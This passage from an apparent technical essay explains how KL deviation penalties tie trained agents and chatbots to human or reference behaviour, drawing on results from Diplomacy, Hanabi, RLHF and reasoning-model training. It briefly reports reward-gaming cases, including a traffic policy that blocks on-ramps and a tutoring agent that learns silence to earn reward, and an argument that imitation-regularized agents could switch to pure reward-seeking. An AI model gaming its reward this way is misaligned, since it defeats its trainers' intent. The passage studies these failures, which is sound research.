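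Chess and Go are different because they are two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods for such games converge to a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Real programs can fall short of this, as KataGo's defeats showed, but the guarantee doesn't depend on playing like a human. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, even with unlimited computing power. For example, programs that learned to talk using only each other as partners would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

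### A price on unfamiliar moves

The method of Jacob and colleagues, called piKL, starts with a reference policy $\tau$ that imitates human games. Each player $i$ then maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected game reward and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. With a large $\lambda$, the player stays close to human play. With a small one, the player mostly maximizes reward.

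If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. An unfamiliar action $b$ therefore becomes more likely than a familiar action $a$ only if

$$u(b)-u(a)\;>\;\lambda\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}.$$

This is another conformity threshold, but it depends on how rarely humans take the action instead of how often an overseer corrects it. Suppose humans choose the familiar action half the time and the unfamiliar one once in 10,000 times, and rewards run from 0 to 1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the unfamiliar action must earn 0.85 more reward, which almost never happens. With $\lambda=0.001$, an advantage of 0.0085 is enough.

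### Chess and Go

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used the kind of tree search described in the previous section, guided by a network that imitates humans. The chess networks, called Maia, imitate online players of a given rating. A larger constant $c$ in the search formula keeps the search closer to the human model, so $c$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$. The table shows how often each method's first choice matched the human's move, with 50 simulations per move.

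| Players | Human model alone | With search, best $c$ | With search, smallest $c$ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Searching ahead made the programs stronger and more human-like. With well-chosen settings, they won more than 85% of games against the human-imitation model without search, and they predicted human moves better than it did. Jacob and colleagues suggest that search improves prediction because strong players plan ahead, which would also explain why it helped most in predicting the moves of the highest-rated chess players. An imitation of human play can miss moves that people find by calculating, so a heavy penalty for deviating from it can make a program less like the people it imitates.

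These results don't show that staying close to human play helps a program win at chess or Go. The opponent was the imitation model, which is weaker than the strong players it copies, and AlphaGo Zero became much stronger without training on any human games. Human-like play in chess and Go is useful for other purposes, such as giving people an opponent they can understand and learn from.

### Diplomacy

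In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and winning without such help is very hard. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to propose alliances through their moves.

Each turn, piKL works as follows:

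1. The human-imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. A value network trained on human games estimates how good the resulting positions are for each player.
3. The algorithm repeatedly samples an action for every player and shifts each player's policy toward actions that would have scored well against the others, after subtracting the penalty.
4. The program plays according to its average policy over these repetitions.

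Jacob and colleagues tested one piKL player against six copies of the human-imitation policy. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

| $\lambda$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored well above an equal share. With a smaller deviation penalty, $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 6 percentage points higher than the same search without a penalty and also predicted human orders better.

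One likely reason the penalty helps is better coordination with human-like players. Another is that the value network learned from human games, so its estimates may be less reliable in positions that humans rarely reach. The benefit was smaller against a mixture of human-like and other programs, where piKL with $\lambda=0.001$ scored 32.9% and a similar search without a penalty scored 31.3%.

### Diplodocus

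Bakhtin and colleagues extended this method in DiL-piKL, which replaces the single $\lambda$ with a range of values. When the program predicts what might happen on a turn, it draws a new $\lambda$ for each player at each iteration, usually between 0.0001 and 0.1. It therefore accounts for both players who stick closely to human habits and players who mostly maximize their score. For its own move it uses $\lambda=0.0001$, except on the first turn, when it uses 0.01 so that its openings look more human.

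With $\lambda=0.0001$, the one-in-10,000 action from the earlier example needs an advantage of less than 0.001. The program is therefore almost free to choose unusual moves, but it assumes that many other players will respond as humans would.

Bakhtin and colleagues combined DiL-piKL with self-play to train two versions of an agent called Diplodocus. They entered both in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. The tournament also included two other programs, BRBot and DORA. BRBot learned to score as highly as possible against the human-imitation policy, with no penalty on its own moves. DORA learned only from self-play, without human data.

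| Player | Rank among 43 with at least 5 games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% |

DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, also without human data, but it scored slightly less than an equal share in the seven-player game. This supports the idea that self-play fails in the seven-player game because of the other players, not because the game is too complicated.

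The tournament provides weaker evidence for the deviation penalty itself. BRBot also did well, with scores within the margin of error of those of both Diplodocus agents. In a separate test among programs, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot. But five of the eight other programs also used DiL-piKL, which may have favored Diplodocus.

Starting from human play wasn't enough either. A version of DORA that began with human-imitation networks scored only 15% in the same test, because self-play without a penalty gradually moved it away from human play.

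Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do." Another thought that Diplodocus-Low made some moves you wouldn't expect from a human, but that these were stronger than a human's. If so, the small penalty for departing from human play had not removed the agent's novel but correct moves.

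### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they try to play cards of each color in order. They can give a limited number of hints, each identifying only which cards have a given color or number. Experienced players use conventions that give hints extra meaning. For example, telling a partner that a card is red might mean "play this now." A team can score up to 25 points, and three mistakes reduce its score to zero.

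Programs that learn through self-play also develop conventions that partners who didn't train with them can't interpret. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that teams of programs from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer programs with three kinds of partners.

| Training method | Copies of itself | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows written human conventions |
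|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.5 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Self-play with added randomness and a pull toward written conventions | 24.3 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

With the added randomness, programs from separate training runs could play well together, scoring 24.4. But it didn't help them play with human-like partners, so AI systems that agree with each other may not agree with people.

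For the last row, a language model read a description of conventions that people use and wrote a program that follows them. A neural network then trained through self-play, with a penalty for giving low probability to that program's moves. With this deviation penalty, the network scored 0.2 points lower when playing with copies of itself, but about 10 points higher with the human-trained bots and 18 higher with the convention-following bot.

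The strength of the penalty also matters. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) started with a policy that matched 67% of human moves and trained it further through self-play. Without a penalty, the match rate fell to 33%, and the new policy worked badly with the original one. With a penalty weight of 0.13, the match rate was 61%, and the policy scored 23.4 when paired with itself, the highest of any tested. With a weight of 0.7, the policy scored zero in 113 of 5,000 games, compared with none at 0.13.

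But a program can also become easier to work with without copying people. Off-belief learning uses no human games. It prevents many arbitrary conventions by limiting how a program may interpret its partner's past moves. When Dizdarević and colleagues tested it with human-like bots, it scored 21.0, compared with 10.2 for plain self-play and 12.8 for a policy trained with a penalty for departing from the play in a small set of human games. It scored only 5.2 in the table above, which suggests that it still does poorly when a partner relies on specific conventions.

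### Hanabi with human partners

All these partners were programs, but Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an extension of piKL with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They compared it with a program trained to respond as well as possible to a human-imitation policy, with no penalty for departing from human play. Such a program can learn strange moves that happen to make its simulated partner play better. A real person may find these moves baffling or even quit the game.

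The researchers paired 56 people of mixed skill with each program and with human experts they hadn't played with before. The average scores were 17.2 with the piKL program, 16.7 with the unpenalized program and 14.5 with the human experts. Expert participants did best with other experts, scoring 23.1 together and 19.3 with the piKL program. Experts also played repeated games with both programs, scoring 22.2 with the piKL program and 21.2 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance ($p=0.097$). These experiments support learning from human data more clearly than they support adding a penalty.

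The scores a program earns with other programs may also be a poor guide to whether people like working with it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that these scores may predict people's preferences only weakly to moderately.

### Conventions and habits

The case for conformity applies only to the parts of human behavior that other people rely on. At a four-way stop, drivers rely on each other to go in order of arrival. Many drivers also roll through the stop sign, which others don't need them to do. A penalty for deviating from recorded human driving would encourage a car to copy both habits, although stopping fully is usually correct.

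Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, tried to separate the useful conventions from the rest of human behavior. In their simple computer game, one player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross first. Changing speed cost points, crossing first earned 50, and a collision cost both players heavily. From 3,456 rounds between people, the researchers identified three features of successful crossings:

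- The outcome becomes predictable early.
- One player claims priority while the other yields.
- The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

They described these principles to a language model and trained a small, fast policy to copy its decisions. When this policy played with people, the two players' combined score was 43% higher than human pairs achieved and nearly four times that of a policy without the principles. In matches between programs, it also outperformed policies trained to imitate human movements. Imitating only the most successful rounds worked worse than imitating all rounds, probably because the most successful ones contain few recoveries.

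In this game, following the principles behind human behavior worked better than copying the behavior itself. Real streets are harder than the game, where a round lasted about six seconds and the players controlled only their speed. The comparison with imitation also didn't involve human partners. Still, the result suggests that a trainer who knows which conventions matter can penalize a car for breaking those and leave it free to differ from human drivers in other ways.

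## The penalty for leaving the reference model

In Diplomacy, a small penalty for departing from human play helped a program coordinate with people. Chatbot developers use nearly the same penalty for a different reason. During training, a model of human preferences supplies the reward. The model can be wrong, so the penalty keeps the chatbot close to the kind of text that the model can score reliably.

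A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. It gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes these probabilities in three steps, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, outline:

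1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. A reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. If one answer scores $\Delta$ higher than another, the predicted share of people who prefer it is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A lead of 1 point means about 73%.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn high scores while staying close to a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from before this step.

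The third step maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a deviation penalty in its purest form. Making an answer more likely than it was under the reference model costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### The price of an unfamiliar answer

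As in piKL, the method from the Diplomacy experiments, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. To derive this, let

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

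$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

an identity that also appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference model gives one of them only once in 10,000 times. If that answer scores $\Delta$ higher than the other, its odds after ideal training are $e^{\Delta/\beta}/9{,}999$. For the two answers to be equally likely, $\Delta$ must be $\beta\log 9{,}999$, or about $9.2\beta$. For the rarer answer to reach a probability of 90%, $\Delta$ must be about $11.4\beta$.

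| $\beta$ | Lead needed for even odds | Lead needed for 90% | Share of people who must prefer the answer for it to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.14 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.114 | 53% |
| 0.001 | 0.0092 | 0.0114 | 50.3% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ in RLHF at 0.01 to 0.1. If rewards run only from 0 to 1, the unfamiliar answer can't reach a probability of 90% at $\beta = 0.1$. Its probability would be only 69% if its reward were 1 and its rival's were 0, and 1.5% if the rival's reward were 0.5.

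Scores from a reward model usually have no such ceiling. The last column of the table shows that a clearly better answer can overcome the penalty if the reward model scores it high enough. Extreme rarity doesn't add much to the penalty, which grows only logarithmically as answers get rarer. A one-in-a-million answer needs a lead of $13.8\beta$ for even odds. But if raters mark down unfamiliar text, the answer has to overcome their bias as well as the penalty.

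These are best read as the probabilities of kinds of answer, such as proofs that use a particular method. The exact wording of a page always has a tiny probability, but the formula holds equally for a group of answers that share a reward.

### Lost variety

If two answers have the same reward, the formula gives them the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that this is true at any $\beta$. An unfamiliar answer that is as good as its rival stays at 1 in 10,000 even if the penalty is weakened.

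In one experiment, researchers asked a small language model to produce either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally. Across several values of $\beta$, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with a model that produced a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The formula doesn't fully explain this, because it preserves the original model's odds when the rewards are equal. Unless those odds were extremely lopsided, the training process must have narrowed the model further.

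Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. With $\beta=0.001$, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about $10^{43}$. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. If the reference model finds both equally likely, ideal training at $\beta=0.1$ turns this 4-to-1 preference into odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. This can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40% use another, by the same calculation the model will use the more common method about 98% of the time and will rarely try the other on a problem that requires it.

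Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this loss of variety. But a stronger penalty would have preserved more of it, and at $\beta=1$ the answers would have kept their 80–20 split. The penalty has two parts with different effects:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The entropy, $H(\pi)$, is higher when the model spreads its probability over many answers, so this part encourages variety. The cross-entropy, $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, discourages answers to which the reference model assigns low probability, because it is higher when the model gives them.

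The narrowing comes from maximizing expected reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this and describes the KL penalty as only opposing the collapse. An experiment by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, supports the argument. They trained language models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. With a weaker penalty, the models favored that side more strongly and were worse at choosing the other side's answer even when told to. The reward therefore causes most of the narrowing, while the penalty's cross-entropy part makes the familiar answer the one likely to remain when rewards are equal.

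*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the reference model could give above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But a probability above zero can still be as small as the minority's 0.0001% in the example above, so the proof doesn't rule out collapse in practice.

Slocum and colleagues propose giving entropy its own weight, $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, an equally good answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference model rises to about 1 in 100. The answer still needs a reward lead of $9.2\beta$ to reach even odds, but it no longer almost disappears when its lead is smaller. In their experiments, models trained this way produced more varied text and solved more hard math problems when allowed several attempts. Setting $\alpha$ too high lowered the quality of the text.

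GX-Chen and colleagues instead refund the penalty on good answers. Their method, MARA, replaces the reward of every answer above a chosen threshold with

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $z$ is the answer above the threshold that the reference model finds most likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the one-in-10,000 answer gets a bonus of 0.92, which is just enough for even odds. In the test with 1 and 2, GX-Chen and colleagues found that many runs now produced both numbers about equally often. In a drug design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, 6,834 compared with 6,569.

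MARA comes close to what a trainer would want, because it penalizes unfamiliar answers only when they lack a good score. But it depends entirely on the score, so if a reward model gives a strange and wrong answer a high score, MARA cancels the penalty on that answer too.

### Overoptimizing the reward model

The main argument for the penalty is that reward models make such mistakes, especially on text unlike the examples they learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones.

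The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, the true score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constant $b$ was smaller for larger reward models. In an invented example with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and returns to its starting level at about 148. Gao and colleagues think the score declines mainly because the language model starts writing text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length long after it stops being useful.

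The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the true score depended only on how far the language model had moved from the reference model. For the same distance, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score but not the true one. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits the formula for the penalty, which contains no information about which unfamiliar answers are good.

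New ratings from people can supply that information. Gao and colleagues consider a trainer who covers the same distance in $k$ stages and trains a new reward model on the language model's latest answers at each stage. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the stages' distances add up to $d$, the final true score rises by $b\,d\log k$. The trainer can then let the model move further because people have judged the unfamiliar answers.

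More ratings should also make the reward model more accurate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) develops a scaling law for settings where the reward model's accuracy depends on the amount of preference data. The law closely fit the paper's experiments, in which a much larger model stood in for human raters.

### When the reference model is only an imitation

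The penalty protects against a bad reward only if the reference model makes the bad behavior very unlikely. Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict people can't be relied on to do so in new situations.

Suppose an imitator has seen only careful people. One hypothesis is that they are always careful. Another is that they are careful until some event that has never happened before, and after that do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write as a computer program, an imitator that favors short programs still gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to doing whatever earns the most reward, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 20 bits, however long it continues. More data doesn't help much because simple events that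 have never happened before keep occurring.

This proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea with Mixtral, an ordinary language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for how positive a student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the reference model. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence to 10 or 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, in each 256-token conversation. They chose a fixed limit because an ordinary penalty was either too weak to matter or so strong that the agent learned nothing.

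With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns, and after that even the reference model predicted more silence. An AI judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in about 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in about 85%.

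With a budget of 10 nats, a model can adopt a behavior that the reference model shows once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 22,000 real conversations would include one with such a silent teacher. Completely adopting the unfamiliar correct answer from the earlier example takes only 9.2 nats, so a budget that allows it would also allow many rare bad behaviors.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. It asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an AI that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the real person. But the imitator also rejects a good new action if any plausible model gives it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically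 inhuman behavior in this way could limit superhuman performance, and nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

A reference policy can also be too certain. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a reference policy's average actions the same but steadily reduced how much they varied. The KL penalty grew enormously, and learning slowed or failed. When a reference policy is overconfident, even small departures from it incur a large penalty, including those that would lead to better actions.

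### Penalizing unfamiliar states

A penalty on individual actions can also miss large changes that build up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a program that controls a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. Its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so it learns to give slightly less than the reference policy does. Each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

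They propose penalizing changes in how often the policy reaches each state, or takes each action in each state (the frequencies $d(s,a)$ from the section on robots). They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when the policy does things that the reference policy rarely does. In the table, higher true rewards are better.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
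|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy it was meant to improve on. In traffic control, for example, where the reward was the cars' average speed, the unpenalized policy blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. The penalty on actions prevented such failures but gave almost no improvement in two of the four tasks, while the penalty on states and actions allowed larger gains in all four. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which a trainer wouldn't normally know.

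A penalty on states alone would let a policy reach familiar situations in unfamiliar ways. A robot that grasps a cup from the left could avoid most of the penalty as long as it ends up holding the cup as usual. In pandemic policy, the penalty on states alone did better than the penalty on states and actions, but in traffic control it did much worse. It would still penalize a good result that the reference policy had never achieved.

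For a chatbot that answers a single message, the two approaches are equivalent because there is only one state, the message itself. They differ for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where each action affects what happens next.

### Reasoning models without the penalty

The argument for the penalty is weaker when a program can check the answer. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, often train on math problems with known solutions and code that a computer can test. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its original version included a KL penalty.

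*DAPO* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance and university partners, removed the penalty for leaving the reference model. The researchers considered it unnecessary because a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point. There was also no reward model to exploit, since a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Their model scored 50 on the AIME, a US high school math contest, compared with 47 for an earlier model that trained for twice as many steps. They reported the gains from five other changes separately, but did not report the gain from removing the penalty.

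Clipping, another part of the training, still slowed the growth of rare tokens. It limits how much a token's probability can usefully change in one update. With the usual limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to 100%. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%. A token that starts at 1 in 10,000 then needs at least 35 updates to reach 50%, instead of 47. Clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so large changes take more updates but remain possible.

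*UloRL* (2025) followed *DAPO* in dropping the KL penalty, but NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a weak one, with $\beta=0.0001$. It found that the penalty helped keep training stable and the model's answers varied, but over time slowed learning by "penalizing beneficial divergence." Even a penalty this weak adds up over long answers. With this $\beta$, an 8,000-token answer that departs from the reference model by 0.2 nats per token receives a penalty of 0.16. NVIDIA therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so that changes the model had already made were no longer penalized. ProRL, a related method, does the same. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), training with a fixed reference model stalls after a few hundred steps.

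Some of the trouble may come from how the penalty is implemented. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) showed that the version popularized by GRPO doesn't push the model in the direction the KL formula calls for. Versions that did gave better results on math and on science questions outside the training data. So evidence against GRPO's penalty doesn't always apply to a correctly implemented one.

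A penalty can also help when the checker makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training with an unreliable checker and finds that, without a penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either zero or 100%. With a penalty, the share settles somewhere in between, so the penalty can prevent total failure but can also prevent training from eliminating bad answers.

If the checker is reliable and $\beta$ is close to zero, the penalty hardly affects the choice between a right answer and a wrong one. But ideal training still doesn't make an unfamiliar correct method more likely relative to a familiar one that also gets a full score. It favors the unfamiliar method only on problems where the familiar one fails.

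### Can training find very rare solutions?

Removing the penalty doesn't help with a solution that the model never tries. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 answers at a time, only about 0.16% of the groups contain a correct answer. In the others, every answer fails, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle to learning new kinds of reasoning and proposes a curriculum that builds up from easier problems to hard ones.

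Researchers look for new abilities using pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01% but a pass@10,000 of 63%. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the original model should catch up when both models get enough attempts. Several studies have found that it does. It sometimes overtakes the trained model, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes to training that discards solutions the original model found only occasionally.

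This test can exaggerate the original model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses at a problem would have about a 63% chance of including the right answer.

Other results suggest that long training can make very rare solutions common. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that standard training can't produce an answer whose original probability was zero, but can greatly raise a small probability. It reports that ProRL's model kept gaining the ability to solve new problems in some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problems, but plateaued on others.

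*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that models can also build new solutions from steps they already know. If a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the full problem about 66% of the time, even if it never saw a complete solution during training. As of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities as debated. In this example, the answer depends on what counts as a new ability, since the model could already do each step some of the time but almost never produced the whole solution.

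## Raters and judges who prefer familiar text

A developer who thinks the KL penalty is suppressing unfamiliar answers can weaken or remove it. This won't be enough if the human raters prefer familiar text, because the reward then favors familiar answers too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference "typicality bias" and estimates its size.

### Measuring the bias

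Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To test whether raters of chatbot answers do the same, Zhang and colleagues model the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\epsilon$ is noise. The middle term uses a base model's probability for the text to measure how typical it is. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not yet on human preferences. If $\alpha$ is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers tends to score higher.

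They estimated $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer people found more helpful. With Llama 3.1 405B as the base model, $\alpha$ was 0.57, and with GLM 4.5 it was 0.65. Both estimates had a standard error of about 0.07 and $p$ below $10^{-14}$. An answer whose log-probability advantage over its rival was one standard deviation above average was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful than one whose advantage was one standard deviation below average.

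In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues couldn't match those pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 did the rating in one dataset.

Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be easier to predict, so some of $\alpha$ could reflect good judgment. Some of it may also come from haste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may go by superficial features, and it recommends letting them answer "unsure" instead of forcing a choice.

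### What the bias does in training

The previous section showed that ideal RLHF training gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference model is also the base model that measures typicality, substituting the biased reward gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

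Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the reference model produces one coffee joke 80% of the time and an equally good one 20%. With unbiased raters, ideal training keeps this split. With $\alpha=\beta=0.1$, the power is 2, so the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the second joke falls to about 6%.

The bias also raises the conformity threshold. For an unfamiliar answer $b$ to become as likely as a familiar answer $a$, its true quality must be higher by

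$$(\alpha+\beta)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

The table applies this to the previous section's one-in-10,000 answer.

| $\beta$ | Lead needed with unbiased raters | Lead needed with $\alpha=0.1$ | Final share of the 20% joke with $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 1.01 | 0.00002% |
| 0.001 | 0.0092 | 0.93 | practically 0 |

With unbiased raters, weakening the penalty almost removes the threshold. But with $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold stays at or above 0.92 even at $\beta=0$. Weakening the penalty also speeds up the loss of variety (last column).

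The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because it applies to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers have 200 tokens, the equivalent $\alpha$ is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. The power is then 1.03 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 1.3 at $\beta=0.01$, rather than the 6.7 and 58 that 0.57 would give. Any positive $\alpha$ narrows the model's answers, but for long answers the measured bias may explain only a modest part of the narrowing.

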